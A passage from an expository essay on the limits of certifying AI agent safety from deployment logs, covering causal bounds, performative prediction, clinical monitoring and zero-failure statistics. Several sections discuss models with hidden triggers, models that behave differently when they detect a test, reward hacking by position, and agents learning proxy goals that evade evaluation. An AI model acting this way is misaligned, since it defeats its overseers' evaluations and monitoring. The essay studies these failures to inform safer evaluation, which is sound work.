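If q is one half or less, the right side is at least 1, and two success rates can never differ by more than 1. So an observer can rule out a decision only if z occurred in more than half of the logged cases. If z occurred in 80% of them, d's success rate must have exceeded that of d\* by more than 25 percentage points. If z occurred in 95%, a difference of just over 5 points is enough.

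In the coding company's log, 5% of sessions had write access. Suppose the assistant can either edit the user's files directly in those sessions or copy them first. If the company gives everyone write access, the log alone cannot rule out either choice, even if copying worked in every write session so far and direct editing never did.

This result is so strict because the observer knows nothing about why some sessions had write access. If the company had switched access on at random, sessions with and without it would otherwise have been alike, and even 5% of a large log would show how each choice turns out. A grounded agent would know this too, so the observer could predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues show that partial knowledge also helps. For example, the bounds become tighter if the observer and the agent both know that one recorded variable accounts for all confounding between the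 changed condition and the outcome.

### More environments and more information about the target

An agent that has correct beliefs about several environments is easier to predict, because fewer internal models fit everything it has done. Theorem 2 covers environments in which some of the variables that will change in the target have already been set. Suppose the target combines write access with no approval prompts, and that in the source each condition holds independently in 60% of sessions. Both hold in only 36%, too few to rule out any choice. If the company also runs a deployment in which every session has write access, 60% of those sessions will lack prompts. By the rule above, an observer could then rule out a choice that did worse than another by more than 67 points. That condition is still demanding, but the example shows why a company learns more from changing one thing at a time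 than from collecting more logs from the source.

Sometimes the agent learns that its surroundings have changed without learning how. A hospital might tell its AI that the new patients differ in blood pressure but give no figures. Theorem 3 shows that the observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The lowest possible preference gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, the same as with no record at all.

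Data about the target's inputs can restore some predictability, provided the agent also gets the data and updates its model. In one version of the medical example, the hospital wants to treat older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in the source. By Theorem 4, the preference gap in favor of B is at least −0.55 for patients with high blood pressure. The lower bound for A is −1, so the extra data do not help in that direction, and the observer still cannot rule out either treatment. Unlike the condition in Theorem 1, this bound is not tight, so the agent may be more predictable than it appears from these figures.

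### Imperfect beliefs and unknown goals

Real agents will have some false beliefs even about familiar surroundings. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1. In the medical example with the second drug, the two lowest possible gaps then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider agents that act only on utility differences above some amount λ. For these agents, the sum in Theorem 1's condition has to exceed 1 + λ instead of 1.

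The agent may also have learned to pursue something that only resembles the recorded utility. Suppose the medical AI maximizes its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows recovery. The lowest possible gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the recorded measure, both drop to −1.

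In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that these bounds cover only substitute goals that stay correlated with the real one when conditions change. They study how to train an AI system to answer honestly, and call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both under all training conditions. For example, developers might train a system to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as the standard. Even if every verdict is right, the system may learn either to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals call for different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that may produce any of the agents that perform best in an ambiguous environment may produce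 one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

The proof concerns training, but the same reasoning applies to a deployment log. If two goals would lead to the same action in every logged situation, the log contains no evidence about which one the agent has.

Researchers have produced this failure in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result with a language model. The right answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose by position. In both cases, anyone reading a log from the original conditions would have seen the agent doing what its developers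 wanted.

An observer can learn even less about an agent's fairness. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the agent believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. This is a counterfactual question, which belongs to the "imagining" level of Pearl's hierarchy. Whatever the agent's past behavior, the possible values of the difference it believes group membership would make span a range of width 1 that includes zero. So no record of behavior can show that an agent intends to treat a group unfairly, or that its treatment of the group is close to fair.

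### Harmful conditions that the record seldom contains

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, does not need the assumptions about the agent's beliefs and goals that Bellot and colleagues need. The paper considers any model whose behavior depends on a hidden context, or trigger, that is rare in the test data and common in use. The trigger does not have to be planted deliberately. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow but whose owner lives where it snows on most trips. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would also fit this description.

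Let ε be the share of tested cases that contain the trigger, and δ the share in the deployment that the tester wants to know about. In this formula only, L is the difference in average loss between cases with and without the trigger, where loss runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that after m independent test cases, any method of estimating the average loss in that deployment has an expected error of at least

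(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for some model.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m cases contains the trigger, and the tester sees the same results from both models. But their losses in deployment differ by δL, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. The theorem's factor of one quarter is somewhat more conservative than this argument requires.

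Suppose the trigger always causes harm (L = 1) and occurs in 30% of cases in the deployment, but in only one in a million test cases. With 100,000 test cases, the bound is

(0.3 × 1/4) × 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.075 × 0.905 ≈ 0.068.

The expected error is thus at least 6.8 percentage points, which is too large for a company to certify a harm rate below 1%. With a million test cases, it would still be at least 2.8 points. If the trigger never occurs in the test data, the bound stays at 7.5 points no matter how many cases the tester adds.

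Srivastava writes about tests before release and recommends monitoring after release as one remedy. Monitoring does help with the deployment it covers. If the trigger occurs in 30% of sessions, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent sessions will include it, although the system may already have done harm by then. Applying the theorem to an old deployment's log and a new deployment goes beyond the paper, but the inference is fairly safe because the proof requires only that the sample come from one mix of cases and the claim concern another. The old log then takes the place of the test data, so a company with years of monitoring can still face the same limit as a tester before release.

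A log may tell a tester less than the theorem's test data would, because sessions from the same user tend to resemble one another, so 100,000 sessions may contain less variety than 100,000 independent cases. It may also tell the tester more if it includes the agent's written reasoning, which could differ between a safe and an unsafe model even while their actions are the same. The theorem assumes that nothing the tester sees differs until the trigger appears.

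Srivastava's result for testers who choose each case based on earlier answers is much weaker. The guaranteed error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is less than one part in a million in the example above. To get a large error against such testers, Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction in which someone in the deployment holds a secret key for producing triggers that no feasible search could find. So the theorems give much less reason to doubt a determined search for triggers than to doubt a log, whose cases depend on what users happened to ask for.

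### How much weight the worst case deserves

Both papers describe the worst case among all models that fit the data. Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation that their bounds cover every possible behavior and assign no probabilities. In the medical example, a company might consider model 2 too implausible to take seriously, since B did better among the patients whose blood pressure was already high. If the company can say how plausible each internal model is, it can calculate a probability of harm instead of a range, but it has to defend those judgments with evidence from outside the log.

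Different internal models matter only where they lead to different actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many ways of attributing beliefs to a system may make the same predictions in the situations people care about. For next month's sessions with the same users and tools, the company can probably ignore which model is right.

Real agents may also be smoother than the worst case, behaving similarly in similar situations. If so, their behavior in a target situation close to the logged cases is fairly predictable, just as a limit on how fast harm can change with experience narrowed the range for newcomers with write access. But it is hard to know which situations an agent treats as similar. Moving a coin or reordering the answers looks like a small change to a person, but it revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

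Knowing how an agent was trained could help exclude some internal models. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether one can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its training. It covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 environments unlike those in training. A regular pattern in such results would give a company independent grounds to expect its own agent to generalize one way rather than another, at least if that agent was trained similarly.

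Access to the model's internal activity can help too. Srivastava considers a probe, a program that reads this activity and flags cases in which the trigger seems to be active. Suppose a probe flags 85% of trigger cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 10% of sessions in the target, the corrected share of trigger cases is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 6.25%. The calculation uses sessions from the target, so it cannot replace a trial there, and it assumes that the probe's measured error rates also hold in the target. Asking the agent what it would do is easier, but Bellot and colleagues caution that its answer may not match its later actions.

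Experiments on behavior can in principle reveal more about an agent's goal than any log can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which such experiments can identify the goal. The agent must maximize its utility perfectly and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must see everything relevant and be able to design the environments. A company that only reads its logs does not design the environments its agent faces, so it does not meet the last condition even if the others hold.

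### Robust agents and causal models

Perhaps very capable agents are easier to predict, because they have to understand their surroundings to do well. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision after every local intervention (a change to one variable that does not depend on the others) and after every random mixture of such changes. Then, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, one can use its decisions to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

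The method is to vary the mixture of interventions to find the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. At each point, both decisions have the same expected utility, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions that are close to the best under these interventions.

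In the medical example, suppose patients respond to the second drug as model 1 describes. An agent with model 2 would then prescribe A and cure 20% of them instead of 80%. An agent that does well after every change of this kind therefore cannot have model 2. An observer who knows that an agent is robust in this sense, and knows its goal, can predict its choices by working out which decision is best in the target.

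But a log from one deployment doesn't show that the agent is robust, so the observer has to learn that some other way. The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions after a large set of interventions, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents that are robust to fewer changes reveal less of the causal model. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The doctor could have had good results on the old ward for years without knowing this.

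Their theorem also takes the agent's utility as given. As Friedl and colleagues stress, a capable agent with the wrong goal would understand its surroundings equally well and use that understanding to pursue the wrong goal. Finally, the theorem covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that do not change the surroundings on which the utility depends. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for agents that do act on their surroundings. If such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, one can extract from its choices a model that predicts the results of its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random. Both results require someone to give the agent many different goals and observe what it does. A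 company can arrange this in a test environment but cannot expect its users to do it.

Bellot and colleagues also caution that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, because structural causal models generally leave out feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause. For example, after a coding assistant makes a bad edit, its user may check more carefully or give it easier work, and the next session in the log will then reflect what the assistant did in the last one.

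## When deployment changes the people and data being monitored

Research on performative prediction studies feedback between a model and the people it affects. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where someone who says "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. For example, a navigation app that tells everyone leaving a concert that a side road is the fastest way home may cause a traffic jam there.

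*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, and the larger payments make default even more likely. The paper develops a theory of such cases, which also shows what we can and cannot learn from a log of a system that people react to.

### A map from models to data

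Machine learning usually assumes that the population stays the same whichever model a developer deploys. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that would arise if somebody deployed a model with settings θ. In Pearl's terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from the intervention do(θ). The map does not change over time, so deploying the same model twice should produce data with the same distribution.

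The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. For example, it could be 1 if the case ends in harm and 0 otherwise. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

Changing θ affects this average in two ways, because it changes both how the model handles each case and which cases arrive.

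A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model would do better, so retraining on those data gives back the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins of two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Here μ sets the coin's own bias, and ε sets how strongly the prediction influences the toss. The table gives the results for coins of type +1 when μ and ε are both 0.2 and the loss is the squared error.

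| Model | θ | Predicted heads | Actual heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if predictions had no influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match its records exactly. The optimal model exaggerates, but this makes the coins more predictable and so lowers the average loss. Someone who only compared predictions with outcomes would pick the stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that you can confirm a model is stable from its own data alone, but to confirm it is optimal you need to know how well every other model would do on the data each would produce.

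### When retraining settles down

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining the model, which may change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, given how smooth and how strongly convex the loss is.

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. The right side contains the ordinary distance between the two models' settings. W is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were sand, counting the amount moved times how far it travels.
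- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If either the settings or the case changes by one unit, the slope with respect to the settings changes by at most β.
- The curvature γ says how steep-sided the loss is. Its graph is bowl-shaped, and its slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round reduces the distance to that model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

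If the settings of two deployed models are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the average loss on the two sets of data differ by at most βεr at any given setting. At the best setting for one set of data, the slope on those data is zero, so the slope on the other set is at most βεr. Since slopes rise by at least γ per unit of distance, the best setting for the other set is at most βεr/γ away. Retraining therefore brings the models closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1, so if one of them is the stable model, which retraining does not change, each retraining moves the other closer to it.

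Without such a condition, retraining may never converge. Suppose an event never happens if the model gives it a probability of one half or more, and always happens otherwise. A developer who retrains on the latest data will keep switching between predicting 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any single assumption of the theorem can prevent convergence.

Once retraining has converged, the logs change little from month to month. Harm can still be common, and the stability of the logs is not evidence of what users would do with a different model.

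### What the old log can say about a new model

Let θ_S be the model in the source deployment and θ_T the model in the target. The log contains cases from D(θ_S), but the certificate concerns PR(θ_T), which depends on D(θ_T). By running the new model on the logged cases, a company can estimate how it would do if nobody adapted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk:

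DPR(θ_S, θ_T) = average of ℓ(z; θ_T) over cases z from D(θ_S).

The difference between this and PR(θ_T) comes entirely from the change in the data. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_z when a case changes by one unit (L_z is the Lipschitz constant of the loss). Moving some probability from one case to another then changes the average loss by at most L_z times the amount moved times the distance. Adding up all such moves gives at most L_z times the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which is itself at most ε times the distance between the models. So

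|PR(θ_T) − DPR(θ_S, θ_T)| ≤ L_z × ε × ‖θ_T − θ_S‖.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use bounds of this type to choose which models to try next. If the bounds show that a model must be worse than one already in use, a developer can reject it without deploying it or a similar one.

Suppose the coding assistant carries out a share θ of requests without asking the user first, and that asking always prevents harm. As θ rises, users hand over more risky work, so that risky requests make up 2% + 10% × θ of the total. Of the risky requests that the assistant carries out without asking, 1% cause harm.

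At θ = 0.2, 4% of requests are risky and the logged harm rate is 0.2 × 4% × 1% = 0.008%. The company wants to raise θ to 0.8 while keeping the rate below 0.05%. If 4% of requests were still risky, the rate at the new setting would be 0.8 × 4% × 1% = 0.032%, which is within the limit. But after users adapt, 10% of requests are risky and the rate is 0.8 × 10% × 1% = 0.08%, which exceeds it.

The bound equals this error. Let z be 1 for a risky request and 0 for any other. At θ = 0.8, a risky request adds 0.8 percentage points to the expected harm, so L_z = 0.008. The sensitivity ε is 0.1 and the distance between the settings is 0.6. The product of L_z, ε and this distance is 0.00048, or 0.048 percentage points, which is the difference between 0.032% and 0.08%.

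The company could have used the bound to foresee the problem only if it had known ε. It could not calculate ε from the log, because that requires comparing data from two models and the log has data from only one. All the rules in this table fit the log equally well.

| Share of requests that are risky | At θ = 0.2 | At θ = 0.8 | Harm rate at θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% − 5% × θ | 4% | 1% | 0.008% |
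| 4%, whatever θ is | 4% | 4% | 0.032% |
| 2% + 10% × θ | 4% | 10% | 0.080% |
| 20% × θ | 4% | 16% | 0.128% |

In the first row, users become more careful when the assistant asks less often, and the harm rate does not change. A longer log at θ = 0.2 would not be enough to determine which row is right.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proves a similar result for models that always give the same prediction for the same inputs. Data from one such model cannot separate the prediction's effect on the outcome from the inputs' effect, because the prediction never varies independently of the inputs. In the coin example, the stable model's log shows 75% heads, which would also fit a coin with μ = 0.25 and no feedback. This is a failure of coverage, since the log has no cases in which the same coin received a different prediction. A survey also called *Performative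 Prediction* (2023) adds that developers have to record the predictions, along with the inputs and outcomes, to have any chance of learning the prediction's effect.

Even a correct estimate of ε can go out of date. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that for a traffic app, ε is roughly proportional to the number of users, because a route recommendation causes a jam only if enough people follow it. A company that doubles its user base may therefore increase the feedback without changing the model.

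### Accurate predictions that do harm

Monitoring a released model with the usual measures of accuracy can fail to reveal that it is harmful, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to use less radiotherapy for advanced cancer because the treatment has side effects, so it treats only the patients whom a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it helps most.

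The table adds invented survival rates for two groups of equal size. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as one half.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumors | Survival, fast-growing tumors | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Patients with slow-growing tumors | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

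The model looks more accurate after deployment because the hospital's decisions made its predictions come true. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

To interpret a rise in AUC, one has to know how doctors treated patients before the model was deployed. If nobody had received the treatment earlier and doctors now gave it to patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC would mean that those patients were doing even better. A fall in AUC can also be misread. When doctors use a model to treat the patients at highest risk, successful treatment makes those patients' outcomes more like everyone else's and lowers the AUC, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. These conclusions assume that there are two groups of patients in a constant mix and that doctors previously treated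 either everybody or nobody.

Checking calibration does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that, for example, 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the outcome. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it left treatment unchanged wherever treatment affects the outcome. Perfect calibration throughout therefore suggests that the model made no difference to patients' outcomes.

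A self-fulfilling model can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that reserves a scarce treatment, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model might exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improved enough to help them, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received the treatment.

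### Monitoring when predictions change treatment

Monitoring can also mislead when prevention succeeds. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return within a month without extra care. The hospital gives them all a follow-up appointment, and only 20 return. The return rate among flagged patients is then 20% instead of 40%, even though the model identified the right people and the appointments worked.

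Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, consider the simple remedy of monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment. These patients tend to be at low risk, so their overall error rate can mislead. But the method works if one compares patients with the same predicted risk and either of two conditions holds. The first is that clinicians' treatment choices among such patients depend on nothing else that affects the outcome, except factors the hospital has recorded and adjusted for. The second is that any hidden reasons for treatment bias the results by the same amount throughout the monitoring period.

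Suppose clinicians spot and treat the sickest patients among those with a predicted risk of 20%, so that only 15% of the untreated patients fall ill. If that rate later rises to 25%, the hospital can conclude that the risk has risen by 10 points, provided clinicians are still equally good at spotting the sickest patients. A constant bias cancels out when measuring a change in the rate, but not when estimating the rate itself. This kind of monitoring can therefore raise an alarm, but it cannot certify that harm stays below a limit.

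Clinicians' trust in the model affects how well such monitoring works. If they come to treat almost everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain for comparison, and a decline in the model's accuracy may take longer to notice. Still, when Feng and colleagues applied the method to hospital data for a model that predicts nausea after surgery, it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version of the model that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

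*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) later used a simulation to compare six monitoring procedures that correct for the effect of predictions on treatment with a naive one that does not. The naive procedure was the fastest to detect some failures and among the slowest to detect others. A hospital would have had to simulate the particular kind of failure to know in advance which to expect.

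Logs can reveal suspicious patterns without establishing their cause. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a deployed model whose risk scores fell when a patient's laboratory results were out of date. The model was partly using recent tests as a sign that clinicians were worried, so a falling score might reassure them about a patient nobody had tested lately. Researchers had checked for this before deployment and found only a minor effect. The log also suggested that the model influenced clinicians' behavior, but the paper cautions that this association does not prove causation.

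### Feedback in a world that also drifts

The original theory attributes every change in the data to the model. Real populations also change for other reasons, such as a new law or a new season. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore describe the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

P_t is the part of the population that changes independently of the model, and α_t is its share. If this share never falls below α, retraining can follow the moving stable model whenever ε < γ/((1 − α)β). With α = 0.5, the feedback can be up to twice as strong as the original theorem allows. But the total extra loss from lagging behind may grow with how far the stable model moves, so retraining on the latest data works poorly if the outside world changes quickly.

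*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what retraining converges to when feedback is strong. One example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Videos with high predictions get better placement, so people watch them longer. In a simplified version, watch time is s + b × (predicted time), where s depends only on the video's quality and b is the strength of the feedback.

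Suppose s is 4 minutes, b is 0.6 and the platform first predicts 5 minutes. People watch for 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 minutes. The platform retrains and predicts 7, and people watch for 8.2. The predictions approach 10 minutes, where they match the log exactly, although 6 of those minutes come from the prediction itself. If b were 1 or more, the predictions would keep growing. Hardt proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions prevents this. Retraining then converges to a multiple of s, so the platform still learns which videos are better, but not how long people would watch them without its influence.

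Two rounds of retraining are enough to find b in this model. The prediction rose by 2 minutes and then by 1.2, so b = 1.2/2 = 0.6. This assumes that nothing else changed. If a holiday had raised s to 5 minutes before the second round, the second rise would have been 2.2 minutes, and the platform would have estimated b as 1.1. Hardt shows that one sequence of deployments cannot in general separate feedback from outside change without further assumptions.

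Feedback also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, explain that errors carry over because each round's error affects which data the next round collects. In the video example, a share b of each error survives into the next round, and after many rounds the variance is 1/(1 − b²) times that of a single round. With b = 0.9, a nominal 95% interval based only on the latest log would contain the stable prediction about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues give a method for computing correct intervals. In one of their tests, on a system that chooses which language model answers a question and learns from the answers, conventional intervals could also miss the stable point much more often than their stated confidence implied.

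If feedback is strong enough, some guarantees become impossible. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines a method that produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The goal is for this guarantee to hold once retraining has settled down. The paper measures the strength of feedback, called sensitivity here, as the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model. If only an upper bound on sensitivity is known, and that bound is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite amount of data can meet the guarantee in every case without sometimes returning a useless set that includes every possible answer. Below 1, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − sensitivity)². A sensitivity of 0.5 requires about four times as much data as a system without feedback, and a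 sensitivity of 0.9 requires about a hundred times as much.

In the lending example, the sensitivity is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and the highest density is 2, the sensitivity is 0.4. To calculate this, the bank has to know the causal effect of a loan, which past lending records alone do not provide.

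### Measuring the feedback with rollouts

Feedback may be too weak to matter in many deployments. Most users of a spelling checker probably don't write differently after an update. Jagadeesan and colleagues observe that if a model has no effect on the data, a single deployment leaves sampling error as the only uncertainty. Small changes to a model are also fairly safe even where feedback exists. If the coding company raised θ from 0.2 to only 0.22, it would predict a harm rate of 0.0088% from its log, and the true rate after adaptation would be 0.0092%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) suggests judging how strong the feedback is and how serious its effects would be before deciding how much to do about it.

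Monitoring is less reliable when people adapt slowly. If users took three months to get used to θ = 0.8, the harm rate would stay close to 0.032% for the first weeks, and the company might certify the system just before the rate rose past its limit. The basic theory omits this delay because it assumes people respond immediately to whichever model is in use. In Anthropic's permission experiment, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests that some habits change within hours, but others could take much longer.

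A company can measure feedback by deploying the system at more than one value of θ. In a staged rollout, it raises θ from 0.2 to 0.4, waits until behavior settles, and compares the logs. If the share of risky requests rises from 4% to 6%, that is an increase of 10 percentage points per unit of θ. But the difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose less careful customers joined during the rollout and would have raised the share from 4% to 5% even if θ had stayed the same. The measured share would then be 7%, and the company would overestimate the feedback by half.

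A randomized rollout avoids this error by running both settings at once. The company assigns customers at random to θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.4, so the wave of new customers affects both groups alike. In the example, the shares would be 5% and 7%, and the 2-point difference would be due to the setting. The company should assign whole teams and keep them on the same setting long enough to adapt. If it chose a setting at random for each request, every user would experience an average θ of 0.3 and form the same habits, so the two sets of requests would show no difference even though the feedback was real. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design for medicine, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others do not.

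Detecting a change in users' behavior takes much less data than detecting a change in harm. The company needs about 1,900 independent requests per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 4% risky requests from 6%, by a standard calculation. It needs about 98,000 per group to distinguish the resulting harm rates, 0.008% and 0.024%. Both numbers would be larger in practice because requests from the same team resemble one another. Using behavior to estimate harm also relies on harm still following 1% of the risky requests, which might change if users began to hand over a more dangerous kind of work.

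Randomizing which patients get a follow-up appointment does not always speed up monitoring. In the simulations by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, it helped detect a failure that affected patients with an appointment, but delayed detection of a failure that affected patients without one. Clinicians gave fewer appointments when they made the decision themselves, so randomizing produced more data about the first group and less about the second.

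Several methods need only small variations in the model. Gao and colleagues, for example, estimate the feedback by deploying slightly different versions and fitting how the data respond. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) presents algorithms that a developer can run without knowing how sensitive the data are to the model, although their performance guarantees still assume that this sensitivity has some limit.

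Small variations reveal the feedback only near the settings the company has tried. Shares of 4% at θ = 0.2 and 6% at θ = 0.4 fit a straight line that reaches 10% at θ = 0.8, which would give a harm rate of 0.08%. They also fit a curve that rises with the square of θ and reaches 14% at θ = 0.8, which would give a harm rate of 0.112%. Adding a stage at θ = 0.6, where the line gives 8% and the curve 9.3%, could show which is closer before the company exposes anyone to the full change.

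## How much a record without failures is worth, before and after a change

Suppose the coding company changes nothing. The 39 harms in its log were all small, such as lost edits, and in 200,000 sessions the assistant has never deleted a customer's live database. This record puts an upper limit on how often deletions happen, though a weaker one than many people would guess.

### The rule of three

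If each session has the same chance p of a deletion, and sessions are independent, then n sessions pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, one solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the rate, is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a particular operation.

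For 200,000 clean sessions, the bound is 0.0015%, or one deletion in about 67,000 sessions. To show that deletions happen less than once in ten million sessions, the company would need 30 million clean sessions, 150 times as many as it has. An assistant that deleted something once in 100,000 sessions, a hundred times more often than that limit, would still have a 14% chance of getting through 200,000 sessions without a deletion.

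Clean records are much more useful for judging common harms than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent clean tests are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. For deciding whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean tests are stronger evidence than 520 tests with one harm would be. But 200,000 clean sessions hardly help to decide whether the rate of deletions is one in ten million or two in ten million, because the record is 98% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower.

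The bound also depends on three assumptions, and the company's log may violate all of them.

- Sessions are independent. Suppose the 200,000 sessions come from 500 teams, and the way a team has set up its project determines whether a deletion occurs. The log then holds 500 independent observations, and the bound is 3/500, or 0.6% of teams.
- The rate is constant. If the company replaced the model halfway through, only 100,000 sessions tell it about the current model, and the bound doubles to 0.003%.
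- The log shows every harm. If it shows only half of all deletions, a clean log limits the rate of recorded deletions to 3/n and the true rate to 6/n. If nobody knows what share it shows, there is no bound at all.

Assuming a constant rate also ignores the difference between read-only and write sessions. The assistant can delete a database only if it has write access, so the 190,000 read-only sessions could not have included a deletion. The 10,000 write sessions give an upper bound of 0.03% per write session. If the company keeps its rule about access but lets write sessions grow to 60% of the total, the bound for all sessions rises from 0.0015% to 0.6 × 0.03% = 0.018%.

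### Experience and extreme requirements

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how much of this requirement a failure-free test can support. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of at least t more is then

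t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. Monitoring would have to cover a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on a single machine, before the chance of another billion reached one half.

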